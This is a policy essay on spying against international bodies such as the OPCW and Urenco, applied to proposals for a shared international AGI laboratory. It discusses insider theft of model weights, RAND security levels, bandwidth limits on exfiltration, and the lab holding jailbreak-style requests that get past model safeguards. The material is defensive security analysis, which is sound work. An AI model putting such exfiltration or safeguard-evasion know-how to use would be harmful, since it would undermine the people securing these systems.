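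All the evidence comes from governments that were in open conflict with Russia, and no court has tested it. The United States charged seven GRU officers, including the four from The Hague, but they live in Russia and are unlikely to stand trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* states that the charges are only accusations. Still, to fake the evidence, the Dutch would have had to forge many small items that fit together, and Russia has not shown that any of them is false.

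### Protection by the host state

The MIVD stopped the operation. The OPCW had no power to follow suspects through the city or search a car in a hotel car park. Bijleveld said the Netherlands, as host state, had a particular responsibility to let international organisations work safely. The OPCW agreed that protecting its headquarters was the host's job and thanked the Dutch.

The Dutch kept the operation secret for almost six months. They might have kept it secret longer, but in August the US Department of Justice asked Dutch prosecutors for help with its own investigation. Bijleveld said she chose that day to speak because the American indictment was going to reveal the details anyway. Her government also hoped that naming the officers would make it harder for them to work abroad.

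It is unclear when the OPCW found out. Its statement says Dutch officials briefed the Director-General on 4 October, the day of the press conference, and UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* gives the same date. Neither mentions an earlier briefing, though there may have been a private one. Without a warning in April, the OPCW would not have known to replace passwords that the equipment might have captured.

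A host state protects an international body well when doing so serves its own interests. The Netherlands was already in a bitter dispute with Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014 with 196 Dutch citizens on board. One of the four officers had also taken part in an operation against the investigation in Malaysia. In New York, the host state itself spied on the UN. It is hard to say what the MIVD would have done if it had found an American or British team in the car park.

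Britain's role was also awkward, because one of its intelligence services helped protect the inspectorate that was checking a British accusation against Russia. This did not affect the samples, but it let Russia portray the OPCW as dependent on Russia's opponents.

In April 2022 the Dutch civilian intelligence service turned back a GRU officer who was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, another international body in The Hague. He had spent years posing as a Brazilian. The court had accepted him, and could hardly have uncovered such a carefully built identity by itself.

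### Rules for staff and files

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids OPCW staff to pass anything they learn about a member state to any government, organisation or person outside the secretariat. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it, and the ban on disclosing confidential information has no time limit. In serious cases the Director-General can lift an employee's legal immunity so that a national court can try him. These rules are meant to prevent leaks by officials and the kind of private debriefings that UNSCOM's loaned staff gave their governments. They deter people who fear being caught, but not an intelligence officer whose own government would protect him.

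The OPCW must also give a member state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. The state can then object to someone it suspects of spying, but for office staff the Annex gives it only a right to be notified, not a veto. Iran's agreement with the IAEA goes further and lets Iran reject inspectors.

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) sets three levels of classification. "Restricted" covers routine confidential letters and internal papers, "Protected" covers inspection plans and reports, and "Highly Protected" covers samples, test results and site plans. A member state chooses the level for the information it supplies. The OPCW records who has seen each confidential item and when, and nobody may copy a Highly Protected document without permission from a senior colleague. Files on inspected sites carry codes instead of names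 as far as possible. A spy on the staff would therefore see only some of the files, and there would be a record of which confidential items they had seen.

The OPCW keeps its most sensitive data on a classified network, separate from the one its staff use for email and the internet. The Wi-Fi equipment in the car probably would not have reached the classified network, but it could have captured staff email passwords, and ordinary correspondence can be revealing. The OPCW also requires supervision of anyone who repairs the classified network's hardware, a rule that would have made it harder for American technicians to hide antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. Isolating the network protects mainly against outside interception and does little to stop an authorised employee from copying what is on the screen.

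Other rules protect inspected states from the inspectors. Equipment, clothes and belongings can carry information out of a site, for example in chemical dust, so the policy lets a state have inspectors change their clothes or, as a last resort, keep the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors may not record anything unrelated to chemical weapons, and sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the site. These rules make an inspection less useful as cover for spying, but inspectors can still remember what they saw.

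The main gap is that every member is entitled to the other members' declarations and to general reports on inspections, whatever their classification. This is deliberate, because members would not otherwise trust the treaty. Members must protect what they receive and tell the OPCW on request which individuals have seen it, but the OPCW cannot check their answers. A government can therefore lawfully obtain much of what a spy would want, as the United States does through its seat on the IAEA's Board.

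### Coded samples

The OPCW depends on national laboratories to test many of its samples, and some of these laboratories belong to defence ministries. It can check the results it gets back, which UNSCOM could not do with its radio recordings. The Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the inspected site. The OPCW labels the samples with codes, so the laboratories do not learn where the samples came from, and it adds control samples whose contents it already knows.

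If a laboratory lies about a result, the other laboratory will probably contradict it, and if it overlooks or conceals a chemical in a control sample, the OPCW will notice. The laboratories also sign secrecy agreements, and must destroy or return what they do not use. These safeguards do more to make outsourced analysis trustworthy than any government promise could. They would be hard to apply to radio intercepts, because an analyst cannot make sense of messages without knowing whose they are.

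The Salisbury case showed that the controls work well but that the codes can hide little in a famous case. On 14 April, the day after the Dutch expelled the four officers, Lavrov announced that the Spiez laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating drug, and said he was quoting its confidential report. Four days later the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample. Two laboratories had found the chemical, as expected, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury.

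Lavrov may have learned of the finding without a spy, because the OPCW had prepared a classified report for its members that, according to Üzümcü, included it. But Lavrov also knew, or guessed, that Spiez was one of the laboratories. If he had the Spiez report, Russia got it some other way than through the four officers, who never reached Spiez. A chemist who received a rare nerve agent to test in March 2018 could tell where it came from even if the sample was unlabelled.

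### What happens after a breach

If a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate. If the state rejects his findings, it can go to a commission of twenty people, four from each of five regions, whom the member states appoint for two years at a time. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only when two states in dispute have agreed to one beforehand.

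The procedure suits a case in which a company suspects an inspector of leaking a manufacturing process and its government brings the complaint. It is of little use against a hostile intelligence service. If the Director-General finds a member state responsible, he can ask that state to help resolve the matter and can raise it with the Executive Council, where the state's allies may sit. The Annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. The response to the operation in The Hague came from governments. The Dutch foreign ministry summoned a Russian diplomat, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018) records that the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand denounced Russia's cyber operations.

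### Leaks and hacking since 2018

Russian hacking in the Netherlands continued after the officers were named. In a later statement carried by Privacy-Web, the MIVD referred to the OPCW case and warned that Russian hackers were targeting the country because Western aid to Ukraine passes through it.

The OPCW's best-known loss of documents since 2018 came from inside the organisation. In May 2019 an internal paper appeared online in which an OPCW engineer doubted that the gas cylinders found in Douma had fallen from the air. The OPCW's published report had pointed towards an attack from the air. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their confidentiality obligations. Their supporters said they had exposed the suppression of evidence. The investigation did not accuse them of working for a government, but Russia used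 the leaks at the UN to attack the report and discredit the OPCW. The OPCW can itself impose only mild penalties on former staff: a written reprimand, a ban on working there again and the loss of some benefits.

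## Proposals for a single international AI laboratory and the secrets it would hold

A shared AI laboratory would be an international institution that alone could develop the most advanced AI. The inspectorates and the UN hold information about governments, while the laboratory would hold a technology that its members might want to use. Most proposals for such a laboratory aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work people do. These proposals address the risk of theft by outsiders but include very little about the members' own intelligence services.

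### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory with a monopoly on training models that use more than a set amount of computing. It suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member states would make cloud computing companies block anyone else's training runs above that limit.

Any country could join, though powerful states such as the United States and China might found it. The computers would be in one isolated facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but accepted that this would make security harder. Members would share the benefits, including new medicines and later the profits, but would not automatically see the research. MAGIC would vet its findings before passing them to other researchers, even those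 from member states.

Staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues saw that wide membership conflicts with security. They proposed that many countries join the ban on outside development but that few people take part in the most advanced research.

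The paper does not discuss spying by members or specify who would carry out the background checks. A laboratory would need help from each researcher's home government, which could provide false information, as the Soviet government did when it invented careers for the intelligence officers it sent to the UN.

The paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as evidence that "secret information can stay secret". The project stayed secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British delegation, gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb. His case suggests that a trusted partner can unknowingly bring in a spy.

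*Taking control* (2023) repeats the MAGIC proposal and adds regular tests for weaknesses in the laboratory's security. *A Narrow Path* (2024) also calls for a joint international research body.

### Intelsat for AGI

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes copying Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run a global commercial network of communications satellites. It argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because AGI would mainly have commercial uses.

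Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this idea into a draft treaty, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and votes. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone, but major decisions such as releasing a model's weights would need a two-thirds majority. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MAGIC limit.

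The project would pay one or more AI companies to do the work. Half of its computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut them down. Countries outside the project could use some of its models and receive part of its profits if they stopped training advanced models of their own. The offer is partly meant to give them less reason to steal from the project.

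The draft treaty requires that nobody be able to steal the models, "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". This provision is aimed at theft by non-member states. The treaty also guards against the possibility that the United States, a member, might seize the data centres once AGI existed. The weights would therefore be encrypted and divided among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

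Dividing the weights protects a stored copy against open seizure, but protects it less against secret copying. A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and the models would run in data centres on members' territory. The draft does not cover what members' intelligence services might do there.

Forethought acknowledges that involving more governments could make information security harder. It chose the five English-speaking founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. But despite those arrangements, the NSA did not explain the suspicious signals from Baghdad when GCHQ asked about them in 1997. American and British agencies also appear in many of the best-documented cases of spying on the UN.

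In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one reader thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible" in a multilateral project, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. The proposal had left the question for future work.

### What there would be to steal

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they are the product of its spending on data, methods and computing. A thief gets the benefit of that spending and can remove the developer's safeguards. Running the model still requires suitable chips, but far fewer than training it did.

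A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, which gives the laboratory some time to notice. But someone inside the building could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' own equipment as well as in data centres.

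Training methods and unpublished findings are harder to guard. They include how to prepare the data, which settings make a large training run succeed and which promising ideas have already failed. A researcher can remember much of this and explain it at home a year later, leaving no trace on any network. What he remembers will be incomplete, and his government will need chips and engineers to use it. But the methods will still be useful for training the next model, when stolen weights would be out of date.

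A better training method could also weaken the ban on outside development. If it produced the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a government could train that model in secret more easily, or stay below the legal limit. Hausenloy and colleagues recognised a similar danger in MAGIC's own safety research, because techniques for making small models more capable could make the largest ones much more capable too. They wanted MAGIC to vet such work before sharing it, but vetting would not stop a researcher from describing it to his government.

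The laboratory would also hold details of its own security and of its models' weaknesses, such as requests that get past a model's safeguards. A spy could use these to steal the weights later or to misuse a model that members may use. This information leaks as easily as a method, but the laboratory can make it worthless by repairing the fault, provided it learns of the leak.

### How a monopoly changes the incentives

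According to Forethought, one advantage of a monopoly is that the weights are easier to protect. This is plausible, since a developer without rivals can work slowly and keep fewer copies of them.

But a monopoly also makes each copy of its model more valuable. When several companies have similar models, a government that steals one gains little that it could not buy or develop a few months later. If everyone else has stopped developing them, the stolen model may be the only one of its kind outside the laboratory's control.

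Members would also have a defensive motive for theft. They would have given up their own advanced programmes, so a secret copy would protect them if another member seized the laboratory or shut them out. Forethought designs the project to guard against an American seizure, and the other founders' intelligence services would presumably take that danger seriously too. A monopoly could therefore make theft harder while giving more governments a reason to attempt it.

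### Why CERN is a weak guide

CERN shows that many countries can pay for and run a very expensive laboratory together. It offers much less guidance on secrecy, because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A member's intelligence service would gain little by stealing CERN's findings before they were published.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a laboratory that controls a technology by concentrating it in one place. CERN's control comes from the size and cost of its particle collider, which, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied onto a drive. The CERN page they cite for this is an announcement that one of the collider's experiments had released data to the public.

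*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign's proposal, also draws on CERN but treats the Baruch Plan of 1946 as the better model. In that plan, the United States proposed to the UN that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. Governments never adopted the plan, so there is no record of how well such a body would have kept secrets.

PYMNTS, a business news site, summarised an article proposing a joint AI laboratory modelled on the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Those laboratories are a better guide to preventing accidents than to stopping espionage, because airlocks and protective suits can contain a virus but can't stop a scientist from sharing what they know about it.

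### Urenco and its secret machines

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is a closer precedent because several countries share it and it depends on secret technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up in 1970 under the Treaty of Almelo. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that most reactors need, and they can also produce uranium for bombs.

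Burr recounts in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that the United States sought an understanding with the three countries to keep centrifuges secret, and that this understanding took effect in 1960. John McCone, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying".

Under the Treaty of Almelo, a joint committee of the three governments supervised the partnership. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, explained the partnership's security rules to the British parliament (Hansard, 1979). The governments had agreed on minimum standards, but each applied them in its own country. Citizens of any fourth country needed the committee's express permission to see confidential information.

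### A. Q. Khan's access to the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, his security check consisted of a questionnaire, on which he claimed he would soon become a Dutch citizen.

According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, Khan was supposed to see only "restricted" papers, but he received secret ones because of a misunderstanding. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that was to be produced at Almelo, in the Netherlands. He was allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. Someone also saw him with a writing pad in the production area. The file is inconsistent about his clearance, because it also records that he was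 cleared for secret work. But nobody had asked the joint committee, and a security officer had to retire for failing to inform it.

Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, told Dutch investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. A later review, published by the Dutch government's publication service, Officiële bekendmakingen, repeats this testimony. Veerman also said he had been offered free trips to Pakistan. In the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), he recalled that the authorities arrested him, questioned him for three days and told him to keep quiet.

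Khan lost access to the centrifuge project in 1975 and returned to Pakistan that year. He then wrote to former colleagues for more information. A Dutch court later sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison over two such letters, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on a technicality, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel.

A secret Dutch report of July 1979 concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, quotes a passage saying that he might also have seen drawings for the 4M, then the most modern type, and records that the version the government gave parliament left out the 4M. The ministries released the original in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

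The designs spread beyond Pakistan to Iran and Libya. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors had found an enrichment programme in Iran based on Urenco's designs. Diplomats said the inspectors also saw equipment in Libya that was clearly based on the designs of Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate.

Khan did not spy for any of Urenco's members, so his case is weak evidence of how often partners steal from each other. It does show that one partner's carelessness can expose another's secrets. The British file contains no sign that he planned a theft when he was hired in 1972. India's nuclear test in 1974 may have prompted him to steal. If so, even a thorough check at hiring would not have caught him.

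### Partners who were not told

The Netherlands told its partners about Khan years too late. According to Hansard, Lamont complained that the joint committee had not been told of Khan's departure in 1975 and did not learn of the apparent breach until long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. The committee received interim findings in June, and Britain received the full report in October.

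The U.S. Department of State's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979), a cable from the American embassy in The Hague, shows that Dutch officials were already discussing Khan in February. They told visiting Americans that Pakistani buyers had asked Dutch firms for centrifuge parts, and even a complete machine, in late 1976 and early 1977. One of them mentioned Khan's later stay in Antwerp and asked whether Pakistan had all the blueprints it needed. Robert Gallucci, who later became UNSCOM's first deputy chairman, replied that Pakistan appeared to have access to the necessary technology. The joint committee did not receive even an interim report until four months later.

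It is unclear why the Dutch kept quiet. Tam Dalyell, the British member of parliament who had called the debate, suspected that they were embarrassed. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980), which raises the more charitable possibility that they did not fully understand it. Both explanations could be true of different officials.

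Dalyell argued that with an earlier warning, Britain might have moved sooner to stop exports of inverters, which supply centrifuges with electricity at the right frequency. Britain began to control the relevant types only in November 1978. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, so a warning might not have been enough. But Pakistan had to buy or make thousands of parts before it could use the designs, and export controls could at least slow it down. A government that already had the chips could start using stolen model weights at once.

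The joint committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle but poorly applied. It agreed on closer monitoring, with regular reports from each country's security authorities. But governments still enforced the rules at home, so the committee still depended on them to report their own failures.

### Machines without the designs

Later agreements let more countries use Urenco's centrifuges without enabling them to make their own. Specialists call this black-box supply because the customer runs sealed machines and does not learn how they work inside.

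The Treaty of Cardiff, published in the Tractatenblad as *Verdrag tussen de Regeringen van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (2005), brought France into the partnership. One company, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), develops and makes the centrifuges for Urenco and its French competitor. The treaty treats information built into the machines as classified, just like information in a document. All four governments must agree before the technology leaves their territory.

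World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* notes that Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses a European centrifuge design made in the Netherlands. A 2011 agreement, published in Tractatenblad as *Overeenkomst tussen de Regering van de Verenigde Staten van Amerika*, set terms for any further American plants. Only people cleared by their own national authorities may see classified information, and the United States may not lower the classification of that information without its partners' consent. American secrecy law also covers some of the information such a plant generates, and the European partners can see it only through a special procedure. A shared AI laboratory with half its computers in the United States could face similar restrictions on its own results.

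The laboratory could copy the black-box approach by letting members send requests to a model without giving them its weights. This would suit members that only wanted to use the model, but it would protect less against a member that hosted the data centre, because the weights would be on its territory. Anyone who copied the weights would have a working model, and the original would keep running as before, whereas a customer who takes a centrifuge apart still has to learn how to manufacture it.

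### Britain's military request

Partners can also disagree about what they may do openly with a shared technology. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence purposes. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, 2026).

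The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint enterprise to make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it does not forbid Britain from building a separate military plant with the same technology. The partners could use their votes in ETC to refuse to supply centrifuges, but those votes would be internal company business. The Dutch government supported the request and said that Britain had reserved this right when Urenco was founded, though it is unclear whether anyone wrote the reservation down.

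The MAGIC paper does not say what a member country's armed forces could do with knowledge that the country's researchers brought home. Forethought's draft treaty makes the project the owner of its work and promises countries in good standing that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. It does not say whether a member's military or intelligence services may use what its citizens learned at the project if they stay below the limit on training runs.

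## Keeping members' intelligence services out of a shared AI laboratory

A shared AI laboratory would need protection from the governments that own it. Most advice on securing AI models is written for private companies and assumes that the thief is a foreign state. In a shared laboratory, several of the states most likely to steal its models would have citizens on the staff and votes on the board, so the usual advice needs some changes.

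### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed a scale for the security of model weights, after interviewing about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They defined each level by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

1. SL1 stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
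3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than a hundred of these a year.
5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would be a top-priority target, so it would need SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. The specialists they consulted disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best intelligence services. Known thefts can't resolve this disagreement because, according to several national security experts, most such attacks never become public.

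Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose knowledge is years ahead of published research, working for years with up to a billion dollars. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The FAR.AI talk *Security* pointed out that developers don't publish the security level they have reached, but Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has published its aims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of large research teams, but doesn't promise that Anthropic will reach that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company does commit to keeping at least its existing protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could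 help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says these protections aim to stop "most attackers" from stealing weights, which suggests something near SL3. In the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was strengthening the encryption around the weights of its new model, Astra.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

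### Staff the laboratory employs itself

Inspectors on loan to UNSCOM reported to the governments that had lent them. A laboratory could hire and pay its staff directly, as UNMOVIC did. It would also have to forbid governments to supplement their citizens' salaries or hold jobs open for them, because a researcher who expects to return to a government job still has reason to please that government.

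If the laboratory employed all its staff directly, it would lose some of the people it most needs. Leading AI researchers work for a small number of companies, and many who would come on loan for two years would not resign. Direct employment also does not remove family ties. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates, and all three work even when staff have permanent contracts.

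Background checks are the usual remedy. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance, with deeper interviews and closer monitoring for people with more access to the model weights. They call this the best approximation of government vetting that private companies can manage, and they leave open whether it is good enough. In an international laboratory, a second government could also check each candidate, in case the candidate's own government had planted him. But the second government might block a good scientist for political reasons, as the American loyalty boards could.

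### Equipment that rivals have inspected

American technicians who installed UNSCOM's relay stations reportedly hid listening antennas in them. A shared AI laboratory could reduce this risk by buying all its equipment instead of accepting gifts, and by letting several members that distrust one another take apart samples of the equipment. Rivals such as the United States and China would each look hardest for the other's devices.

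Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unauthorised code and that the host computer cannot access their memory. Data travelling between sites would pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, a practice they take from the NSA. A shared laboratory could buy one device from an American company and the other from a Chinese company, so that an agency with a secret way into one would still have to break the other's encryption.

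The same trick is harder with AI chips, because so few companies make advanced ones. Anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection, and testing a sample of chips could miss it if only a few were altered. A member that found a flaw while inspecting equipment could keep it secret and exploit it, so at least two rival members should inspect each type of device separately. All this takes months, though a laboratory without competitors could tolerate the delay better than a company can.

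### Work the laboratory does not send out

UNSCOM recorded Iraqi radio traffic but relied on national agencies to decode it, and those agencies decided what UNSCOM got back. The equivalent material at a shared AI laboratory would be its models, training data and security logs. The laboratory would be tempted to send some of this to companies, which have more experience of training large models, and to governments, which hold the secret knowledge needed to test, for example, whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon.

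Keeping this work in-house would require a much larger staff, and the laboratory would still lack the classified knowledge. For tests it couldn't do alone, it could adapt the OPCW's method by giving two rival agencies the same task and mixing in questions whose answers it already knew.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. If a contractor ran the laboratory's models, the laboratory could use such a check to detect whether the contractor had altered or replaced them, but not whether it had kept copies.

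### Isolated networks and slow connections

The NSA decrypted the UN's video conferences, and Russian officers parked beside the OPCW to attack its Wi-Fi. The obvious defence is a network with no wireless equipment and no outside connection. In the design of Thiergart and colleagues, the rooms normally have no windows, and shielding keeps the computers' stray signals from reaching a receiver outside. The model weights sit in a more closed part of the network, which runs only code that staff have tested and approved.

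Researchers still need the results, so some data has to leave that inner part, and hardware at its boundary limits how fast anything can come out. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.3 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but would need about 97 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

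The thief would have to use the whole connection for those 97 days, which somebody would surely notice. If he took only a tenth of the capacity to hide in ordinary traffic, he would need more than two and a half years, and the model would be out of date before he finished. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, would cut the time over the full connection to 49 days but make the model somewhat worse.

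A limit of one megabit per second allows about 20,000 words of English text to leave every second, which is plenty for a research staff but far too little for a service with millions of users. Some of the specialists RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly hamper legitimate work. The limit suits a laboratory that keeps its best models for research better than one that promises every member daily use of them.

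The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted drives, so guards, searches and the rule that nobody works alone have to protect those transfers. They also warn that such rules might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. That could be a problem for Forethought's plan to put half the project's computers in the United States and half in other countries.

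AI companies have begun to learn how much isolating their networks hampers research. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, though without matching physical security, to measure how much such networks would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. OpenAI wrote that meeting stricter standards for its research computers had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI mainly aimed to contain its own models, but many of the same barriers would also obstruct a thief.

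### Research ideas

A 3,000-word memo explaining a new training method would cross the one-megabit-per-second connection in about a seventh of a second. Any bandwidth limit strict enough to stop it would also keep the laboratory from working.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. A model's weights can stay on a few guarded machines, but ideas spread through code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The specialists they consulted thought even weak attackers could obtain ideas through people. Some leaks happen without a spy, as when an employee says too much at a conference.

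Such leaks could be very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. If that pace continued, a government that obtained two years of the laboratory's methods could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. This slows research, because people repeat one another's mistakes and miss useful combinations of ideas. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. A company whose staff live in one country might be able to impose these, but an international laboratory would have to control when its Chinese, American and French researchers could go home, and their governments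 would probably object.

### Two nationalities for every copy

Soviet staff at the UN gave internal budget information to their country's delegate. A laboratory can't prevent every disclosure by officials, but it can make it hard for one person to release the model weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and two to be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms. A shared laboratory could also require the two people to come from different countries.

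An American and a British employee would be a poor pair to watch each other, since the NSA asked GCHQ in 2003 to help it spy on Security Council members. An American and a Chinese employee would watch each other more closely. But people aren't always loyal to their own country. Shevchenko passed secrets to the CIA while he was the highest Soviet official in the UN Secretariat.

This rule would make night shifts and emergency repairs harder, and a member could halt the laboratory's work by calling its citizens home. RAND's specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which would leave most member countries of a large organisation without a citizen who had access.

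### Reporting a breach

Staff who notice something wrong need a safe way to report it. Washington recalled Colonel Moore from UNSCOM after he had clashed repeatedly with the engineer behind the camera network, and the Dutch authorities told Frits Veerman to keep quiet about A. Q. Khan. A laboratory could set up a reporting office that no single member controls, guarantee the jobs and residence permits of staff who use it, and require the office to inform every member within a fixed number of days. Such a deadline would have helped Britain and West Germany, which learned of Khan's access years late.

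People can also use a reporting channel to leak secrets or spread false accusations. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to tell a warning from a leak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside safety evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A laboratory could avoid some disputes like this by writing down in advance what staff may disclose and to whom.

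### Help from the services it has to keep out

RAND concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Intelligence agencies know unpublished attack methods, have access to records that employers can't see, and have long experience catching spies. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that companies can vet people well enough without government involvement. Their draft already relies on American government standards for secure rooms, shielding and encryption, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed to it.

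An American company can accept this help with few worries, because the NSA is on its side. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to protect "America's strategic AI assets", which makes sense for a country defending its own industry. A shared laboratory that relied on the same programme would be trusting one member, the United States, to keep out every other member's intelligence services as well as its own.

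The agency's advice might be good but incomplete. An agency that knew of a weakness in the laboratory's software might keep quiet and exploit it, as the NSA apparently did when it found Chinese intelligence inside the UN's network.

The laboratory could ask several rival services for help and show each one's advice to the rest. This would expose bad advice, but each service would share only what it was willing to let its rivals know, which would exclude its best methods. The remaining advice may be enough for SL4, but it is hard to see how it could be enough for SL5.

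### What the host state controls

The country hosting the laboratory can do things that no foreign service can. RAND warns that protecting model weights is significantly harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets at home. The United States has such a history, since the NSA relied on an American telecommunications company to spy on the UN in New York. The host can also use its police to stop a courier or its army to seize the building.

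The laboratory would also depend on the host for electricity, which the host could cut off. A large AI data centre can use as much power as a city. The power cables are another risk, because changes in power use can reveal something about what the computers are doing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want special equipment between the grid and the secure rooms.

Staff from other countries need visas, which the host country can refuse. In 1988 the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly met in Geneva to hear him. A laboratory can't move its data centre to get around a refusal. A host that delayed visas for one country's researchers could also upset the balance of nationalities on which the two-person rule depends.

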